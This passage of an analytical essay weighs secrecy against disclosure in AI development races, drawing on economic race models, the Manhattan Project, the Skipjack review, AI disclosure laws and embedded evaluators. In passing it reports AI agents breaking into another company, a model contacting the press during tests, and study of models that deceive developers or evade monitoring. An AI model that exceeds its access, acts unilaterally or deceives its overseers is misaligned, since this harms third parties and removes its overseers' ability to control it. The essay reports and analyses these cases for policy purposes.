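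When the model includes luck, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is usually safer if both countries know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. The exception is when leads are highly decisive. In their plotted example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the more dangerous arrangement switches at *m* = 6. Countries that know they are level are most tempted to cut corners when small leads decide the race, but they quickly become careful as luck starts to matter more. A country that doesn't know its rival's position changes its behaviour more slowly.

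It is hard to say how decisive a lead in AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that *m* is high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers are still looking for an approach that works. By that test, disclosure would do more harm late in a project that is only scaling up a known method than in one that still needs a new idea.

Historical examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it matters whether a disclosure is true. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The United States built more of its own instead of giving up. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had over a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the build-up might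 not have happened if Khrushchev had been able to back up his claim.

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and nobody could doubt that it worked. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, but then sped it up. A test failed in December, and the United States reached orbit in January. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its neighbours.

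These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify the missile build-up as a race with a large gap and private information, and Sputnik as one with a small gap and public information. Yet both involved the same two countries in the same month, and a modified intercontinental missile carried Sputnik into orbit. The examples also show countries spending more and moving faster, which isn't quite the same as taking less care.

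### Watching what rivals do

In both models, competitors choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other's choices. But AI companies watch each other for years, and a company that could see a rival slow down might slow down too. In 2026 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models in which competitors can respond to each other, and in both, transparency makes restraint possible.

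*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Pushing the technology further risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Stopping removes the risk, and the firms keep earning money from what they have already built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they advance only up to a limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If the news travels too slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which a disaster is certain.

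A little more transparency can still make things worse. Suppose each firm suspects that the other may be reckless and never stop. A firm with moderate trust in its rival might stop at once and hope the rival does too. But with faster news about the rival, it has the safer option of continuing until it confirms that the rival has stopped. If both firms reason this way, neither stops first. Stopping early makes sense again only when the news becomes faster still. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster no matter how much they can see.

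The second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), deals directly with hidden progress. Firms can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it. Firms can keep to that pace if each threatens to race once it discovers that the other has broken away. But if rivals see a new AI model only when its owner deploys it, a firm can race unnoticed until then and have a lasting lead when they find out.

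Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose safety research moves half as fast as the firms could. A year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and reduces its rival's by about 10%, and both firms discount future profits at 30% a year. Getting ahead of safety research brings a constant risk of disaster. If that risk is below 5% a year, restraint can't last even if the firms reveal everything, because racing pays better. If it is above 10%, restraint can last even if they reveal nothing until deployment. Between those figures, restraint depends on how long progress stays hidden:

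| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest delay at which restraint can last |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 7.5% | 2 years and 8 months |

Kokotajlo guesses that an announcement would come after three to nine months. At a yearly risk of 5.5%, companies would still hold back if the delay were three months, but not if it were nine. The exact figures apply only to this example. They do show that a few months of secrecy can determine whether companies are able to cooperate, but only within a narrow range of risk.

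Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest using an embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. The reviewer could report how fast the company is moving without revealing its methods. This would not guarantee restraint, because when progress is hidden, racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay in revealing it. If two firms each expect the other to race, both will race, even if they can watch each other.

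The model also assumes that a system is harmless until its owner deploys it, which the Hugging Face break-in has already disproved. It assumes too that the firms know the risk and agree about it, while real companies disagree. A company that puts the risk at 2% a year has no reason to slow down alongside one that puts it at 8%, however much they tell each other about their progress.

Projects might do more good by telling each other about their systems' flaws. In this model, a higher risk of disaster makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that races also endangers its own profits. If a project publishes convincing evidence that its system tried to deceive its builders, a rival using similar methods may conclude that its own system is more dangerous than it thought. Sharing safety research also helps. In the example, if safety research moved at 80% of the firms' top speed instead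 of 50%, the risk needed for restraint would fall from 5% to 2%. Both results are consistent with Bostrom's advice to be open about safety methods, and neither kind of disclosure requires a project to publish its capability scores.

### Hiding progress in innovation contests

Economists have studied for decades what happens when competing firms reveal their discoveries, though usually without considering the risk of disaster. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that can either develop a product with their current technology or look for a faster one first. When the firms can see each other's technology, they respond to a rival's discovery by putting more resources into development. An AI company might likewise respond to a rival's breakthrough by giving up the search for a better approach and finishing with the one it has, which would be dangerous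 if the better approach was also safer.

Firms often prefer not to reveal anything. Kim and Poggi find that very large rewards for winning discourage firms from disclosing discoveries, and the prize for building the first AGI may be the largest any firm has ever competed for. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a two-stage race in which firms don't know how hard the problem is. A firm discloses that it has completed the first stage only if it finishes that stage early in the race, and after a certain point no firm discloses anything. If AI companies behave this way, they will become more secretive as they get closer to AGI, and voluntary disclosure will stop around the time outside review matters most.

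A firm may announce its progress to discourage competitors. The same 2016 paper reviews earlier models in which firms reveal progress to show their strength and commitment, or to make cautious rivals give up. This can backfire in an AI race because the cautious rivals are the most likely to give up, which would leave the reckless ones competing with the leader.

A law requiring every company to disclose would overcome their unwillingness to do so, but might create other problems. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, study firms competing to be first to invest in a project that may turn out to be worthless. If the firms are alike and the winner takes everything, disclosure makes no difference to welfare. If some firms already disclose more than others, a policy that pushes them all to be more open may do harm, especially when competition is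 severe. So the fact that a disclosure rule would apply to every company may not be enough to justify it.

The evidence about disclosing methods is better. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares competitions in which entrants can see each other's solutions with competitions, or phases of them, in which they can't. Disclosure can make the best result improve faster, because entrants build on the leading solution. Without it, they have to refine their own weaker solutions or attempt a larger improvement to beat a leading solution they can't see. A project that published its methods would therefore probably speed up its rivals even if they worked no harder.

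Most of this research treats faster innovation as good. But if secrecy wastes effort and delays discoveries, people who want AGI to arrive slowly have a reason to keep capability research secret. The same waste is harmful in safety research.

### Already at full speed

Kokotajlo claims in AI Futures Project's post that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless of disclosure. If he is right, the dispute matters little because, in Armstrong's terms, rivals have already cut safety as far as they are willing to. But the claim also creates a problem for supporters of openness, since rivals who ignore bad news about their position may also ignore evidence that a competitor has slowed down.

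OpenAI's conduct in 2025 suggests that it still had room to speed up. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, which it could not have done if it had already been going as fast as it could. In December, a few weeks after Google released Gemini 3, he declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, which the press obtained, and postponed work on advertising and other products to improve ChatGPT.

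These reactions were fairly small. OpenAI moved people and release dates around, which isn't the same as increasing its total effort, and a company already using all its chips can't quickly get more. Both announcements also concerned products anyone could try, not a hidden AGI. Kokotajlo is predicting what companies will do when they believe AGI is close, and by then they may have no spare capacity to add.

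There is some evidence about safety as well as speed. In the version of its Preparedness Framework published in April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to change its safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm would not rise much. This resembles the assumption in Armstrong's model that one company's safety depends on what it knows about another. But a rival's capabilities alone would not trigger the clause, so a project that published a good safety case along with its capabilities would give OpenAI no reason to use it.

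OpenAI responded to R1 and Gemini 3 after their public release, which also gives some support to the objection that American companies, unlike foreign spies, may depend on announcements to learn about rivals' work. If OpenAI had known about these models months earlier through rumours or departing employees, it would have had less reason to change its plans when they appeared. But its staff may have known the models were coming and been surprised by how good they were, or by how many customers noticed. Investors and customers can learn from an announcement what engineers already knew, and pressure from them may do more than the information itself to make a company hurry.

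By 2026 the heads of several companies said they would like to go more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January, somebody asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of capabilities so that safety research can catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

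If the statements were sincere, companies are racing partly because they expect others to race, and the right kind of disclosure could help them stop. But the statements are weak evidence, because every company gains if its rivals slow down, even one that intends to keep going at full speed. Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz also warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

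The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 is harder to dismiss as a business tactic, because 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed it. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. This fits Kokotajlo's view that the race is already under way and that only coordination can slow it. It also shows that many people inside the companies don't think those tools exist yet. The letter doesn't settle whether announcements speed up a race, since people who want everyone to slow down may still hurry when a competitor pulls ahead.

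The same difficulty arises between countries. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and it is too early to tell whether either will change its pace. On Fudenberg and Koh's account, each government would need to learn quickly and reliably if the other had started to race. A dialogue could make that possible, for instance if the two sides agreed to let inspectors report how much computing power each uses to train new models. The American missile build-up after 1957 began with a government's claim about its own progress, and if officials in the dialogue only make claims of that kind, neither side will know whether to believe the other.

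## Whether such a project can be hidden, and from whom

Inspectors would be useful to the United States and China only if each country could otherwise hide how fast its AI work was progressing. The Manhattan Project is the usual precedent for hiding a project of this size. Its history also includes some of the best-known errors of secret review, and a race that one side had already dropped out of.

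### What stayed secret in the war

About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and its plants and payroll were about as large as those of the American car industry. The public heard nothing about it until President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

Most members of Congress funded the Manhattan Project without knowing its purpose. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, the leaders of the House and Senate knew how important it was, hid its funding in larger spending bills, and told colleagues not to ask about it. When Truman, then a senator, questioned the expense, the Secretary of War persuaded him to drop the matter. By 1945 other members were growing restless, because they could see that the project was enormous but could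 learn nothing official about its purpose. Similarly, people who look at an AI company's data centres today may see that a project is large without being able to learn what it is for.

The secret also leaked constantly. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) cites the project's official history, which counts over 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people, about 100 of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks were careless talk, and the secret survived because hardly anybody who let something slip knew much of it. In 1943 investigators heard that Protestant ministers in the South were preaching about the energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

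Soviet intelligence did better, as the historian David Holloway describes in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, the same month that President Roosevelt's science adviser briefed him on it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, went to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 and passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, used that design.

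The secrecy itself also helped reveal the project. By the summer of 1940, American physicists had agreed to stop publishing important results on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the missing papers, concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge him to start one. His letter may have made no difference. Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the British bomb, pointed out in The New York Review of Books that spies had already reported to Moscow, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Looking for missing papers would reveal little about a secret AI project today, because the leading AI companies stopped publishing most of their methods years ago.

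Even good spies missed things. Holloway has seen no document showing that Stalin knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan, and he believes Hiroshima came as a shock to Stalin. A government that has broken into an AI company could likewise have the company's code without knowing what the company's leaders intend to do with the system.

### Errors inside the wall

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere by starting a nuclear reaction that spread. His colleague Hans Bethe recalled, in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he argued against the idea and quickly convinced Teller. Teller later had Emil Konopinski study the question in detail at Los Alamos. The calculation showed that the hot air would always radiate away more energy than fusing nitrogen would release.

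The report that set this out dates from 1946, the year after the first test, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, although the physicists had worked on the question earlier. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that the report still allowed a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and recommended more work. It also gives a reason to doubt a claim attributed to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, that calculation had put the chance of catastrophe at slightly under three in a million: it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could produce such a figure.

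The physicists who were right about the atmosphere were some of the best in the world, and they were applying laws they understood well. The designers of the Castle Bravo test were also very able, but they badly underestimated its yield. They expected the hydrogen bomb, which the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15. They had expected only the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce much tritium, one of the ingredients of fusion, and had treated the lithium-7, which made up more than half the lithium, as practically inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, and this reaction in much of the lithium-7 added to the explosion. Fallout hit inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

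No one can know whether outside physicists would have caught this error, since they might have made the same assumption. But finding it required somebody to question one statement about lithium-7, and secrecy kept that statement from nearly everyone qualified to question it.

Aschenbrenner's graphite story is much weaker evidence for secrecy than it looks. Fermi withheld his measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which matters because graphite in a reactor has to slow neutrons down without absorbing many. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) suggests that the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published.

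Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) re-examined the German reports in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, and disagree. The physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen put carbon's absorption at 7.5 millibarns, while the modern value is about 3.2. The Germans calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Part of the error came from a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made the absorption figure about 20% too high. The Americans used much the same wrong value, but other errors offset its effect, which is mainly why Fermi's figure of 3.0 was close to correct.

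The rest of the German error came largely from traces of boron in the graphite. Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, found the boron within about three months, but Bothe, who had made the mistake, apparently never heard about it directly. This may be because the German army kept reports secret even within the project, distributing them only to people it thought needed them.

But the correction probably wouldn't have given Germany a graphite reactor. The German graphite contained more boron than any Fermi considered, and supplies of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had ended in January 1940. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron and judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Americans solved the same problem by finding unusually pure coke from an oil company in Pennsylvania. Withholding Fermi's result therefore probably gained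 the United States very little.

### A race with nobody in it

Events in 1939 give better evidence that publication can speed up a race. That spring Szilard and some friends tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to withhold their results on fission. Weart recounts that several American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. In April the group published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction look possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Others might well have measured the same number within months, but by then the first programmes had started.

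According to the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010), Roosevelt approved uranium research in October 1939 because he believed the United States could not risk Hitler alone having an atomic bomb. Holloway cites an estimate that only about 1,000 people ever took part in the German project. The German army gave up responsibility for it in 1942 and the work largely stopped, but the Americans kept racing against it for more than two years.

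In late 1944 an American intelligence mission in Europe found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because of the news. By then the United States also wanted to defeat Japan, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. In Fubenberg and Koh's models, such news helps only if it arrives quickly, but here it came years late, when the project already had other purposes.

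The Soviet atomic bomb project counts against Kokotajlo's argument that foreign spies make announcements redundant. Stalin's spies told him a great deal about the American project, and he approved a research project in September 1942, but it stayed small. In May 1945 its leaders were asking for just 400 more people in their main laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made it a crash programme, and by 1951 over 600,000 people were working on it in some way. The war may explain some of the delay, since the Soviet Union was fighting to survive until 1945. But Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, had also suspected that the spies' information was too good to be true. A government that doubts stolen information may still act when the same thing is demonstrated publicly.

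Holloway began his research sympathetic to Bohr's plea to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, but came to disagree with it. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, and might have taken the news as a threat. Still, Holloway believes a frank statement could have reduced some of the later mistrust. An American advisory committee had recommended one, but at Potsdam in July 1945 Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Apart from arranging a United Nations commission, the two governments didn't discuss the bomb until June 1946. Bohr's proposal would have disclosed the weapon's existence without explaining how to build it, so it was closer to partial disclosure than to the open publication Hibbard wanted.

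AI differs from the bomb in several ways, some of which strengthen the case for secrecy. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, but the Soviets still needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run them. An AGI could also do much of the work of designing its successor, which a bomb can't, so a few months of secrecy could matter far more. But secrecy was easier for the Manhattan Project, which had an army to guard it, a cooperative wartime press, and no need for customers or private investors. An AI company's staff change jobs often, and its executives have to keep telling investors what they expect to build.

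### What a satellite can see

Oak Ridge, a Manhattan Project site, grew to about 75,000 people, and the government kept it off maps. Nobody could hide a large AI data centre like that today. Commercial satellites photograph the site as the builders clear it, and analysts can estimate its power from the cooling equipment. Utilities need years of notice to supply a gigawatt, and local officials have to approve substations and gas turbines. A handful of companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so large orders show up in suppliers' accounts, in shipping records or in complaints from customers further down the queue.

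A government could disguise a site as an ordinary data centre more easily than hide it, because thousands of them already exist. It could also spread the computers over several data centres. But somebody in the electricity or chip business would still know that a very large buyer had appeared.

These signs reveal how much computing power a project has, but much less about what its models can do. If each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling, a one-gigawatt site holds about half a million chips. The building looks the same from above whether those chips answer customers' questions, train a new model, or run AI agents that do research. A company could move a fifth of its chips from customers to research overnight, and an overhead photograph would not show the change.

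Better methods make a photograph of the building even less informative. At the pace of improvement between 2012 and 2023, the same building could after two years do work that would once have needed eight such buildings, without using more power.

In principle, outsiders could compare a company's total computing power with what its customers use and ask where the rest goes. They would need to know how many people use each product, how much computing each answer takes, and how much the company rents from others. Companies treat most of these figures as confidential. Outsiders can therefore tell only that a company might be training something extraordinary, which is true of every leading company.

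Staff movements are a better but ambiguous clue to capability. If a company's best researchers stop giving talks, or junior staff are suddenly reassigned, the company may have made a breakthrough or merely reorganised. Leaks can be more specific. In November 2023 reporters learned that OpenAI staff were excited about a project called Q*, about ten months before the company released its first reasoning model. Readers could not tell at the time whether Q* was important, because rumours of secret breakthroughs are common and most come to nothing.

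### How long models stay inside

Kokotajlo guesses that three to nine months pass between a capability's first appearance and its announcement. Few cases can test this guess because companies rarely say when a model first worked. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it seven months later, in March 2023, which fits his range.

A case from 2025 is harder to classify. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, held its exams on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. It also said that it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for many months. So the public heard about the result within days but could not examine the model. The delay in releasing a model matters more for outside review, because experts need access to a model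 to look for its flaws.

The models behind the Hugging Face break-in were in use at OpenAI by May 2026, about two months before the public learned of the attack. Without the attack, the public might have taken much longer to learn about the models.

These three cases fit Kokotajlo's guess but don't confirm it. They also exclude any model that a company has kept entirely secret. All three come from a period when companies gained customers, staff and prestige by showing off their models. A company might gain more from secrecy if its model could automate the company's own research.

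### Fewer people to keep quiet

Large technology companies have been bad at hiding controversial projects from their own staff. In 2018 Google employees exposed and protested against Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. AI Futures Project argues that an AGI project could avoid such exposure because AI systems would do much of the work, so fewer people would need to know about it.

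The effect could be large. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* people, the chance that it comes out is

1 − 0.999^n

If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 1,000 people and 3.5% with 36, which is one reading of Kokotajlo's "few dozen". The 0.1% is invented, and it could easily be higher for people who believe their project may kill everyone. Still, cutting the number of people lowers the chance of a leak, whatever the chance per person.

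AI workers would also be easier to control than human ones. The company could record everything they write, restrict their access, erase their memories and restart them. They couldn't resign or meet privately with a reporter. The company could also use them to watch the remaining human employees for signs of whistleblowing, or to answer an employee's question without revealing the source document.

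But AI workers may expose the project in new ways. OpenAI's agents attracted worldwide attention by breaking into another company, which no human employee of OpenAI had done. In tests Anthropic described in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the press or the authorities when it saw evidence of serious fraud, if it had access to email and instructions to act boldly. A project could train its models not to do this, but that would also remove one of the few checks on its leaders.

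Money is a smaller obstacle to secrecy than it seems. A company that releases nothing has no revenue to reassure investors, but Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. That sum would not pay for the largest data centres. An established company could pay for them by continuing to sell its older models while using its best one only internally. Customers would see a normal series of releases, each a little further behind the company's best model.

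### What the law makes developers say

Current laws on advanced AI mostly apply when a company releases a model, but three sets of rules reach some way inside the company.

| Rules | What developers must say about internal use | Who receives it | Protection for staff who speak up |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A plan for managing risks from internal use, and summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from it, normally every three months | The public sees the plan; a state emergency office gets the summaries | Covers staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents |
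| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Follows California's law closely | The public and a state office | Mainly the state's general employment law |
| The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025 | Risk assessment during development, with a full report due when the model goes on the market | The European Commission's AI Office | Signatories promise not to retaliate |

SB 53 is the law most relevant to a secret AGI, because it covers the companies that build most of the leading models. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish a report on a new model when they make it available to others. If they only use the model themselves, they don't have to announce that it exists.

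The quarterly summaries should give the state some idea of what the company is doing, but the company writes them, and they cover its own risk assessments. The company could describe its risks as well controlled without saying how capable the model is. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law. Under SB 53, then, an honest company can hide an AGI from the public, though not entirely from the state of California, for as long as it doesn't release the model.

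Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. California's definition mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could argue that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face doesn't qualify, since nobody was hurt and the agents were being evaluated.

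The European rules leave a similar gap. Developers that sign the code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches, or will clearly reach, a set amount of training computation. But the law behind the code generally exempts research before a model goes on the market, and its preamble suggests that a model used purely for a company's own internal processes may also fall outside the rules. An American company that used an AGI only for its own research might therefore have to tell European regulators little about it. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

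An employee who wanted to reveal such a project would have limited protection. California's SB 53 protects covered staff who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. These staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to newspapers or to outside scientists, who might be best able to judge whether the employee is right. An engineer who works on training and has no responsibility for safety may not be covered by these provisions, although the state's general whistleblower law protects reports that the company has broken the law.

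European law is more generous in one respect, since it can protect a worker who goes public if official reports have led to no action or if the public is in imminent danger. But this mainly helps people employed in Europe, and most leading companies do their most sensitive work in the United States.

Protection would also not make anyone believe the employee. A post claiming that the company's model now does the work of its researchers would read much like the company's marketing. Convincing evidence would have to include logs, internal papers or examples of the model's work, and copying those could expose the employee to a lawsuit and give rivals the methods the company was protecting. It also matters which official the employee tells. A White House that already knows about the project may side with the company. The California attorney general is elected by different voters and would be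 more likely to investigate, but may have nobody on staff who can tell whether the model is safe.

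## Ways to get review without wide exposure

A project can get expert advice without publishing its system by showing it to a few trusted people and letting them announce their conclusions. The US government did this with a secret cipher in 1993. Five years later it published the cipher, so anyone could check those conclusions.

### The Skipjack panel

The US government wanted Americans to have strong encryption that its agents could still decrypt during a lawful wiretap. Its solution was the Clipper chip, which used Skipjack, a classified cipher from the NSA. With each encrypted message or call, the chip had to send a packet called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which held an encrypted copy of the key. Two agencies each kept half of what investigators needed to decrypt that copy.

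Many cryptographers distrusted a cipher they couldn't read. NIST invited eleven experts to inspect it, on condition that they obtained a security clearance and kept its workings secret when they discussed their findings, but six declined.

According to *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), the other five spent three days in June with the cipher's designer and NSA staff, worked separately for about a month, and reported on 28 July. They ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer and looked for several known weaknesses. A full evaluation would have taken many years of work, so they mostly reviewed the NSA's own efforts to break Skipjack. Dozens of NSA evaluators had tried, many of them for at least a year. The panel concluded that there was no significant risk of a shortcut attack, and that Skipjack would stay strong even if an enemy learned how it worked.

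One of the five, David Maher, worked for AT&T and was helping it put the chip into a telephone security device, so by a strict standard he wasn't an outsider.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw the next year. Blaze recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA gave him a card containing a version of the chip, asked him to look for interesting uses, and agreed that he could publish his results. He knew very little about the classified design. He wondered how the chip stopped people from using Skipjack without sending a genuine LEAF, and found that the receiving chip relied on a 16-bit checksum. Such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so someone could try random packets until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then send messages that government agents couldn't read. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still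 met its basic objective of secure communications that allowed lawful wiretaps. That may have been true of ordinary users, but criminals had the most reason to go to the trouble of evading wiretaps.

The panel had not approved the LEAF. NSA staff had briefed its members on it, but they left the wider system for a later report because parts of it were still being designed. Blaze's discovery therefore doesn't contradict their conclusions about the cipher's strength. But they had argued for keeping the cipher secret partly because people who knew how it worked could build devices without a proper LEAF, and Blaze weakened that argument by finding a way around the LEAF without knowing the cipher.

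On 24 June 1998, the government declassified Skipjack, a cipher that scrambles a message in 32 rounds. A day later, after several hours of work, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues announced an attack on a 16-round version in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998). The same group later attacked a 31-round version (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, 2005). But that attack takes about 2^78 steps, only four times fewer than trying all 2^80 keys, and it doesn't work directly on the full cipher. Another team's attacks on 24 to 28 rounds turned out not to work.

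Judging by these public attacks, the panel was right that nobody would find a shortcut. But public analysts found how small the cipher's margin of safety was, which the panel hadn't reported. Skipjack contains 320 simple operations called XORs, and removing three particular ones leaves a cipher that a personal computer can break in seconds. The newsletter Crypto-Gram described the design as sound but very fragile. Such fragility doesn't affect people who use the cipher unchanged. It would matter much more for an AGI, because its developers will keep retraining it, and a panel that approves one version may not notice how easily the next could go wrong.

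The Skipjack review probably makes small panels look better than they would be at reviewing an AGI. A complete description of a cipher is short enough for five experts to learn in a few days, and they could also check years of hostile testing that the NSA had already done. Nobody can give reviewers a complete explanation of a trained network, and an AI company may have much less testing to show them.

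### Five ways to limit access

AI developers can limit review in several ways. The table gives typical terms, though each agreement is different.

| Arrangement | What reviewers see | Who chooses them | What they may publish | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored remote access | The model's answers, and perhaps its written reasoning | Usually the developer | Whatever the contract allows | Transcripts for training a weaker copy; ways past the safeguards |
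| Government institutes before release | Models without protections, prototype safeguards, classifier scores | The government, though the developer decides what to share | Main findings, usually without details of working attacks | Those attacks; early news of what the model can do |
| Release to selected defenders | The working model | The developer | Mostly flaws in their own software | Access to the model itself |
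| Secure rooms or sealed hardware | Anything the owner puts inside, possibly the weights | The owner | What the owner approves | What people remember; the contents if someone defeats the protection |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, training records and some staff | The developer | Their conclusions, with some evidence removed | Methods, plans and known weaknesses |

Releasing a model only to selected defenders provides the weakest review of these options. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to chosen organisations, and OpenAI similarly limits access to the full hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra. This lets defenders repair their software before attackers get an equally capable model. Defenders may notice the model behaving strangely, but finding its flaws isn't their job. Giving them access also increases the risk of unauthorised use, as happened when outsiders reached Mythos Preview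 through a contractor.

Sealed hardware has a better record. Blaze's card let him test the chip as often as he liked, while the cipher inside stayed secret until the government released it. A secure room could do much the same for an AGI. Reviewers would run tests on the weights there and leave with only their notes, though the room would protect methods less well than weights.

### Evaluators inside the companies

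Embedded evaluators get the deepest access, but until September 2026 they were mostly an idea. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed them as the first of three steps towards slower AI development and committed Anthropic to taking that step unilaterally. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment, and spoke of "employee-like access".

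Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, adds that much of the risk depends on company procedures that a tester with access only to the model can't check, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it.

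Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a laboratory should serve as its embedded evaluator, which would rule Accenture out. Anthropic's next choice, METR, is easier to defend. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports that METR has six people at Anthropic with employee-level access.

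OpenAI began by publishing principles for its assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that they include time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
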